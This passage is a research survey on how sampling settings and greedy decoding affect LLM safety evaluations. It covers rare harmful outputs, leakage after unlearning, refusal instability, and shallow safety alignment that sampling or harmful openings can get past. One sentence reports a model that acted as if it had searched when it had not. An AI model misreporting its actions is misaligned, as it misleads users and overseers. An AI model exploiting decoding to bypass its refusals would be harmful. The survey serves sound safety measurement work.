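Kempton and Burrell measured how large the effect is in practice. They drew 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts from Llama 2 7B for each setting, after matching the settings in each row for the average amount of rescaling. They then compared the odds between the two texts in a pair with the odds that a single rescaling of whole texts would give. In half of the pairs, the odds were off by at least the factor shown:

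| Amount of rescaling | Top-k | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5,600 ($k = 5$) | 74 ($\tau = 0.91$) | 11 ($p = 0.77$) |
| Medium | 27 ($k = 50$) | 11 ($\tau = 0.95$) | 2.9 ($p = 0.88$) |
| Light | 7.5 ($k = 150$) | 1.6 ($\tau = 0.99$) | 1.3 ($p = 0.96$) |

Typical distortion under top-p is therefore far below the worst case, partly because much of the rescaling affects both texts alike and cancels out. Temperature is in the table because it also rescales at each token. The temperatures shown are mild, and Kempton and Burrell expect greater distortion at the more common settings of 0.7 and 0.8.

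### Is the distortion harmful?

A decoder could avoid the distortion by sampling whole texts without truncation and throwing away any text that contains a forbidden token. This method, called global normalisation, is far too slow for ordinary use, but researchers can test it on a small scale.

Kempton and Burrell found that the global version gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on texts of 15 tokens, and that top-k then did as well as top-p. However, they measured quality by the model's own probability and diversity by entropy, a measure of how widely the decoder spreads its choices. They also proved that the global version maximises the sum of these two quantities among the permitted texts, so it was nearly certain to do well on these measures. Probability is also a doubtful measure of quality, as the empty translations and loops show.

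Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, compared the texts with human writing instead and got the opposite result. They used four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and sampled approximately from the global version. In most settings, the global version scored lower on MAUVE than ordinary top-k or top-p. For the largest model with $p = 0.9$, it scored 0.110, compared with 0.507 for ordinary top-p. The global texts were often disjointed and contained irrelevant symbols or pieces of code.

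Discarding every text that contains a forbidden token favours short texts. If truncation removes 10% of the probability at each step, a 10-token text has a 35% chance of containing no forbidden token, and a 100-token text has a 0.003% chance. Discarding whole texts also favours loops, because truncation rarely removes the high-probability tokens that make them up. Ordinary rescaling at each step offsets the disadvantage of longer and more varied texts, much as a length correction does in beam search. Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion from this rescaling may be useful.

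The results give less support to truncation itself. Plain sampling from the largest model scored 0.587, slightly above every truncated setting, but the gaps between it and the best truncated settings were well within the margin of error. The models were small and wrote without a prompt, so this may not apply to chat systems.

### Sameness that sampling settings did not remove

Models can give similar answers repeatedly even when the decoder allows plenty of randomness. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 with $p = 0.9$. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above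 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a social media page.

Min-p is a truncation method that discards tokens far less probable than the top one. Sampling with it at a temperature of 2 produced fewer near-identical answers, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request are similar even when they express different ideas. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some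 sameness remains, but less than the first comparison implied. Nobody has collected matching answers from people, who may also rely on a few common ideas.

The sameness is easier to see in the content of the answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Top-p may have raised this share slightly. If a single token determines the image, rescaling can have multiplied the river's probability by at most 1/0.9, so plain sampling would still produce a river at least 72% of the time. The preference therefore comes mostly from the learned distribution.

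A high temperature on its own would weaken the preference but ruin the text. Suppose "river" has a probability of 80%, ten other good images have 1.7% each, and 30,000 implausible tokens share the remaining 3%. At a temperature of 2, "river" falls to 3%, but the implausible tokens rise to 93%. Truncation can remove those tokens, which is why min-p, a truncation method, seemed a promising test. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so min-p's failure is weak evidence about other methods.

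Changing the prompt had more effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, and all of them made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A prompt is part of the input, so rewording it changes the learned distribution that the decoder samples from. Rewording can reduce the sameness without retraining, but this does not show that the decoder caused it.

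### Faults that lay in the serving software

In August and September 2025, by contrast, a software fault caused errors that Anthropic's Claude models had not learned. Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traces the fault to a misconfiguration that the company deployed on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

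Truncation offers little protection against a server fault that gives stray characters a high probability, because it keeps high-probability tokens. Comparing ancestral samples with the deployed decoder's output would not reveal the cause either if both came from the faulty servers. Both would contain the stray characters, and a tester would blame the model. Running the same model on different servers shows whether the model or the servers are at fault. Claude models on other companies' platforms did not have this problem.

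Another bug affected token selection. Top-k sampling requires the software to find the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to do this. According to InfoQ (2025), a hidden bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, caused errors in this step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The decoder could therefore choose from the wrong tokens even when the probabilities were right.

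In the same incident, a routing error separate from the two bugs sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers during the worst hour, on 31 August. The three problems overlapped, and InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that their different symptoms and rates did not point to a single cause.

### Why temperature 0 is often not reproducible

On shared servers, greedy decoding often produces different answers to the same input, even though it involves no random choice. This happens because computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

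Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The probabilities can therefore change very slightly with the number of other users. This makes no difference when one token is clearly the most probable, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, and every later token then depends on the changed text. If such a reversal happened at one step in a thousand, a 500-token answer would come out unchanged only 61% of the time ($0.999^{500}$). Providers can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, but this usually makes the system slower.

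This variation cannot produce the range of outputs that sampling does, because it only affects tokens that are almost tied. In the example with 49 outputs, rounding error will not raise the bad answer's token from a probability of 4% above a token with a probability of 96%.

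## How much harmful behaviour does one deterministic answer hide?

A safety tester who uses greedy decoding gets essentially one answer per request, because repeating the request returns the same text apart from rounding effects. Users of a chat system usually get sampled answers, and one greedy refusal is poor evidence of how often those answers will be harmful.

### The arithmetic of repetition

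Let $p$ be the per-query risk, the chance that one sampled answer is bad. If a system samples $k$ answers independently, all of them are clean with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Per-query risk | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
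| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

If 1 in 10,000 answers is bad, a single test finds nothing 99.99% of the time, yet a million queries produce about 100 bad answers. A tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

The same arithmetic limits what a test with no harmful answers can establish. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply a standard statistical bound to sampled answers. If none of $n$ answers is harmful, the risk is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence, or roughly $3/n$. The risk could therefore still be about 3% after 100 harmless answers, and about 0.03% after 10,000. Repeated greedy answers do not count towards $n$, because they are not independent draws.

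### Ten thousand answers to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. The requests are plainly worded, with none of the adversarial phrasing known as jailbreaks. One is for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Five open models, all trained to be safe, each gave one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to every request. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

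| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are shares of requests, not of answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% means that about 232 of the 313 requests drew at least one harmful answer. In principle, 232 harmful answers out of 3.13 million (0.007%) could produce that figure.

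The two columns differ in the number of tries as well as in the decoder. A single sampled answer would also have missed most of the rare cases. Sampling is useful because more answers give more information, and enough of them can even change how the models rank. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

The samples were drawn at temperature 1, so the harmful answers were already in the learned distribution. For most of the affected requests, greedy decoding suppressed them.

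### Measuring a rare risk with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established method for rare events. They draw answers from a second model, the proposal, which is a less safe version of the model under test. Harmful answers are common in its output, and each one then gets a weight that corrects for how much more often the proposal writes it:

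$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)} \, h(y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are answers sampled from the proposal, $q$ is the proposal's probability for an answer, and $p$ is the tested model's. The judge's verdict $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because each possible answer is drawn with probability $q$ and weighted by $p/q$, so its average weight is $q \times p/q = p$, its probability under the tested model.

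Suppose the tested model has one harmful answer, with probability $10^{-4}$, and the proposal produces it half the time. Among 500 answers from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of $10^{-4}/0.5 = 1/5{,}000$. The estimate is $250/5{,}000/500 = 10^{-4}$, which matches the true probability. If the 500 answers came from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

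Real harmful answers take many forms and their weights vary, so the estimates are noisier than this. They still matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure risks of about $10^{-4}$. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to innocent but leading questions. It reduced the number of samples needed most when the behaviour was rarest.

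The method has two weaknesses. First, if the proposal hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the tested model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is right on average over many repetitions. Second, the comparison with direct sampling cannot check very small estimates. Even with 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is far too small for 10,000 samples to confirm.

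### Risks that a search can prove

When a sample contains no harmful answer, the lower bound on the risk is zero, because a model that never does harm would give the same result. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) obtain a higher lower bound by searching instead of sampling. Their program extends the beginnings of answers that look most likely to turn harmful and records their probabilities. Once a beginning is harmful, they count every answer that starts with it as harmful, so they add its full probability to the bound. The total cannot exceed the true risk, even if the search misses some harmful answers.

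The search proved a risk of at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 with top-k sampling. It proved a risk of at least $2 \times 10^{-14}$ for a differently worded request to Phi-4. Direct sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing in either case.

A lower bound of $2 \times 10^{-14}$ proves that the harmful text is possible, but at that risk only one answer in 50 trillion would contain it. The true risk may be much higher. Ordinary sampling gave upper bounds of 5% for Llama and 26% for Phi-4. These are loose because 1,000 tokens amounted to only about 69 answers from Llama and 12 from Phi-4. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, which is a much easier test to meet than giving usable instructions.

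### Information that models were trained to forget

Greedy tests have been especially common in research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular data, such as private facts or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. Scholten and colleagues found that sampling brought back information that greedy answers no longer contained. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured in *Leak@k* how this leakage grows with the number of sampled answers.

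Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

Each score $S_j$ runs from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one. If scores can only be 0 or 1, leak@k for a single question is the repetition formula. To estimate leak@k, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and averaged over every choice of $k$ of them. For example, if one answer scores 1 and the other 199 score 0, a random choice of 128 includes the leak with probability 128/200, so the question's leak@k is 0.64 at $k = 128$.

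The benchmarks were TOFU (questions about invented authors), MUSE-News (BBC news articles) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge, in this case about biology). The table gives the TOFU results at temperature 1 without truncation. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. NPO is a common unlearning method that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant.

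| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Leakage also rose steeply with $k$ on MUSE-News, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO, although the score there measured word overlap with the correct answer.

The retrained model in the last row of the table never saw the facts about these authors, yet its score also rises from 0.169 to 0.622. That increase must come from correct guesses or scoring errors, so the increases in the other rows may not come entirely from remembered facts. One MUSE-News question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy answer was irrelevant, but one of 64 sampled answers gave the correct number, 669. One of 64 answers sampled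 from a model retrained without the article was also correct.

How far NPO scores above the retrained model is a fairer measure of what NPO failed to remove. That gap grows from 0.037 with one answer to 0.123 with 128, so sampling does reveal more surviving knowledge, but much less than one would infer from 0.745. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout.

The table also shows why testers should not put an average risk into the repetition formula. If every question had NPO's average risk of 20.6%, at least one of eight answers would contain a leak 84% of the time. The measured figure is 47.6%, because some questions produce leaks often and others hardly ever.

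The decoder strongly affected leakage. With top-p sampling at $p = 0.2$, which usually leaves only one or a few tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat as $k$ grew, even at temperature 1. Without truncation, it rose even at temperature 0.2. But a flat curve does not always mean that unlearning worked. On WMDP, NPO's accuracy stayed at 26%, about chance for four options, because training had damaged the model so badly that it wrote gibberish when asked for free text.

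Greedy decoding can also overstate a risk. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) tested whether Pythia 2.8B, an open model, would reproduce passages from a collection of Enron emails. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages, while sampling could reproduce up to 9.04%. But if a passage counts only when sampling has at least a 99.9% chance of reproducing it, sampling needs about 169 attempts to match the greedy rate. A memorised passage may be the greedy answer and still have a modest probability, so a single sample will often miss it.

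### From one request to many

The risk of a harmful answer to one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues used the chatbot Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

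If $n$ different queries have risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Often a few queries with high risks account for most of this, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore forecast the highest risk in a large set of queries from a small one:

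1. Measure the risk of each test query.
2. Take the ten highest risks and convert each to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest of 1,000 risks, for instance, counts as one in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose the line gives a highest risk of 0.0006% among 100 queries and 0.03% among 1,000. Between the two, $-\log p$ drops by a third, from 12 to 8. The method assumes it drops by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives a highest risk of about 0.5% among 10,000 queries and 3% among 100,000.

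Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are more dangerous for a developer deciding on a release, though *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that high ones cause false alarms and waste auditing effort.

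Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in them. The method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. All the tests assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and the effect of rewording shows how much the forecasts depend on this assumption.

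OpenAI avoids some of this problem by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has an unreleased model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counts the misbehaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher. Williams and colleagues suspect that their largest errors arose mainly because the test used different sampling software from the live service.

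This method takes one reply per conversation, so it cannot distinguish a common request that rarely gets a bad answer from a rare request that always gets one. It is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so it can be used to study rare requests separately from rare samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output. They calculate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. For example, if 10% of prompts produce output above a certain length, 10% of those exceed a greater length, and 10% of those exceed a third, then one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the third. They found prompts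 that cause extremely long or repetitive output in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities do not predict what ordinary users will see. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also searched for rare inputs that cause failures, and found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 between models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

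### Does one harmful answer in 10,000 matter?

This hidden behaviour may matter very little for a single user. Someone who asks once has a 0.01% chance of getting the harmful answer. Someone who wants that answer would need thousands of attempts and a way to recognise it, and rewording the request is usually much easier. People who have a copy of an open model can also make it less safe directly, as Angell and colleagues did to build their proposals.

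Using a service's total traffic in the repetition formula can also exaggerate the danger, because the formula should count only the times people make that particular request. If a request has a $10^{-4}$ risk of a harmful answer and people make it only 100 times, there is a 99% chance that none of the answers is harmful, even if the service handles a billion other queries a day. Rare harmful answers matter more when the request is common, or when a single answer does all the damage, as with a leaked password.

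It is also unclear how much harm these answers could do. Angell and colleagues give an example, scored 0.75, that offers general steps for making a fake passport, warns that this is illegal and stops at the first step.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge's errors matter more as harm gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, and each request had 10,000 answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. That is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling does not correct for these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, rightly or wrongly. In the leak@k estimates, a single wrongly flagged answer among 200 gives a question a score of 0.64 at $k = 128$.

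The results for Olmo-3-7B limit how much of the effect false alarms could explain. If every harmful verdict on that model were wrong, the judge's false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000, which would account for the model's 17.9%. At the same rate on the other models, false alarms would affect at most about 18% of their requests, far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This limit is rough, because a judge may misread one model's style of refusal more often than another's. A judge can also miss real harm, which would make the counts too low.

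Testers can estimate the rate of false alarms by reading some of the flagged answers themselves, but they have no comparable way to estimate the harm that a greedy test misses.

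## Do sampling settings change how often a model refuses?

Sampling can produce harmful answers that greedy decoding does not, but a higher temperature does not necessarily make a model more harmful on average. Changing the sampling settings can change the overall share of harmful answers, or only which requests get them while the overall share stays about the same.

The unlearning experiments of Reisizadeh and colleagues show the second kind of change. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy answer revealed the fact it was meant to forget for 19% of the questions. When sampled at temperature 1, the model revealed the fact at almost the same average rate, 20.5%. But it revealed the fact in 10.7% of samples for questions where the greedy answer had not, and in only 62.4% of samples for questions where the greedy answer had. These two changes nearly cancel out (0.81 × 0.107 + 0.19 × 0.624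 = 0.205).

### Why a higher temperature can raise or lower the rate

Suppose a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses it, and a single token decides which. The table shows how temperature changes the chance of compliance for four requests.

| Chance of compliance at temperature 1 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 20% | 0% | 6% | 33% |
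| 60% | 100% | 69% | 55% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 75% |

A higher temperature moves the refusal rate for every request towards 50%. The model then gives more harmful answers to requests it usually refuses and fewer to requests it usually answers. The effect on the average refusal rate depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 for eight models, and their results fit this pattern. Sampling raised average leakage for the three models that leaked least under greedy decoding and lowered it for the other five. Leakage rose from 8.3% to 16.8% for the model retrained without the data and fell from 34.3% to 30.8% for the model before unlearning.

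### More changes of label, less compliance

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) looked for both kinds of change in refusals. Four open models each answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or complying. A request "flipped" if its five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

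| Requests that flipped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| Temperature 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Flips at temperature 0 come partly from rounding differences in the hardware and partly from the judge, which sometimes gave identical texts different labels. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5's five greedy answers were identical, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of those sets. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would cause about 51 of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of 643 identical sets got mixed labels, so this inconsistency explains very little of that model's rise from 5.1% to 23.6%.

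A flip is also weak evidence of harm, because one different label among five answers counts as a flip, and many flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels over all 20 answers. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

In a comparison covering all four models, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 despite the extra flips. It was 3.0%, while the paper's other figures imply an average of about 6% over all temperatures. Larsen warns that the low figure may not reflect safer behaviour, since some answers at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help with the request. A judge that looks for useful help would not label such answers as compliance, even though they are not refusals.

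### Studies that found more harm at higher temperatures

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that harmful answers generally became more common as they raised the temperature. They tested two reasoning models that they had trained with their own method, PreSafe, to refuse harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. Looser top-p and top-k settings had a milder effect.

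Incoherent text could have biased this result upwards. The paper defines its rate as the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, and a judge that applied this definition literally would count gibberish as a failure. The judge in this test, GPT-4o-mini, also tended to over-report harm. In the paper's comparison of four judges, about 23% of the answers it flagged were not harmful according to the consensus.

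In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), the effect of temperature depended on the model. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on ordinary instructions, then tested them on 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the average share of harmful responses for the Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. Even for Llama, the ranges from five fine-tuning runs overlapped considerably between the two temperatures, so a researcher with only one run could have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning could move the harmful share from 73% to 82%.

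Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, detected incoherent text and counted it separately. For each of seven models, they took the requests the model refused under greedy decoding, sampled ten answers to each, and counted the requests that received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

| Requests with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples | Temperature 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
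|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

The other two models followed the same trend. Refusals therefore become less reliable at higher temperatures, and gibberish cannot explain this. But these figures include only requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, so they leave out refusals that sampling added.

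The same paper also reports the share of all requests that a model refused or answered as the test intended. For Llama 3.1 8B, this share changed by less than one percentage point between temperatures 1 and 1.5 on each of three test sets. Over the same range, the share of refused requests with at least one lapse in ten samples nearly doubled.

Sampling settings can still change the average refusal rate. Howard and colleagues note that earlier researchers substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained models by changing only the decoding settings.

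### How the first few tokens settle an answer

Refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins, so a small change at one token can decide the whole answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that a Gemma model began its answers to 96.7% of them with "I am unable".

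To find out how much depends on these openings, they tested the base versions of the two models, which had no safety training, with and without a stock refusal phrase inserted at the start of each answer. Without a phrase, the base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. Inserting one reduced the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models could already continue a refusal but lacked the tendency to start one.

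Qi and colleagues then measured where safety training had changed the models. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and its base version at every position in that answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

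The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$, given the request and the answer so far. It is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Training had made the models very unlikely to begin a harmful answer but had done much less to stop them continuing one.

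The chain rule shows why this matters for sampling. Let $h$ be a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(\text{rest of } h \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a whole answer improbable just by lowering the probability of its first token. If that probability is 0.1% and the rest of the answer is almost certain to follow, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.1%. Greedy decoding never chooses that first token, but a sampler sometimes does, and the rest is then very likely to follow. If there are only two possible first tokens, a temperature of 2 would raise the probability of the unlikely one from 0.1% to about 3%.

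Reisizadeh and colleagues observed a similar sequence in a model that was supposed to have unlearned the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 18%. Once it had written "4", the next digit averaged 64%, and the digits after the decimal point averaged 86% each. These figures come from only two samples that leaked the price. Also, ".50" is a common ending for a price, so a model that had never learned this one might also give the last digits higher probabilities.

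The opening words of a response do not fully determine whether the model refuses. Howard and colleagues examined requests that Qwen 2.5 7B refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. That is roughly 21% of all samples, but only 6.6% of the model's answers on the same test set were not coherent refusals, so most of the samples with an unfamiliar opening must have ended in a refusal.

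One reason may be that, before the model writes anything, its internal state already reflects whether it will refuse. A simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from that state alone whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Even if sampling then picks an unlikely token, the request still influences every later token.

### Why safety training concentrates on the opening

Training corrects a model where its predictions are wrong. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that a base model already continues a refusal well once the refusal has begun, so training on example refusals mainly corrects its predictions for the first few tokens.

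Qi and colleagues add that the usual training examples rarely show how to recover from a harmful opening, because people who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

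The researchers tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The KL divergence at later tokens rose considerably, and the model became much less sensitive to sampling settings. Under varied settings, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one test set and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the divergence measurements alone, because they changed the depth of the training and the effect of sampling changed with it.

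This pattern persists in some later models but is not inevitable. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Llama 3 8B Instruct are concentrated in its first output tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to refuse, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment, though the effect peaks near the decision. With the reasoning-based method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the model's token probabilities on safety data still differ strongly from the base model's at later tokens. A single unusual first token should matter less in such models, but a difference in probabilities does not prove that they still refuse at high temperatures.

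### Why results differ between models and requests

Models are much closer to evenly split between refusing and answering on some requests than on others. In Larsen's tests, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text had unstable labels, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers shared the most common label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm had unstable labels. Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" were somewhat more stable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword after the experiment, so these comparisons are exploratory.

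The copyright requests also had a compliance rate of 45.9%. Even if every other request were refused, the compliance rate over all 876 requests would be 5.9%, so an average for this test set may mostly reflect how models treat song lyrics and book passages. Temperature could have quite a different effect on compliance in a test made up of requests for dangerous instructions.

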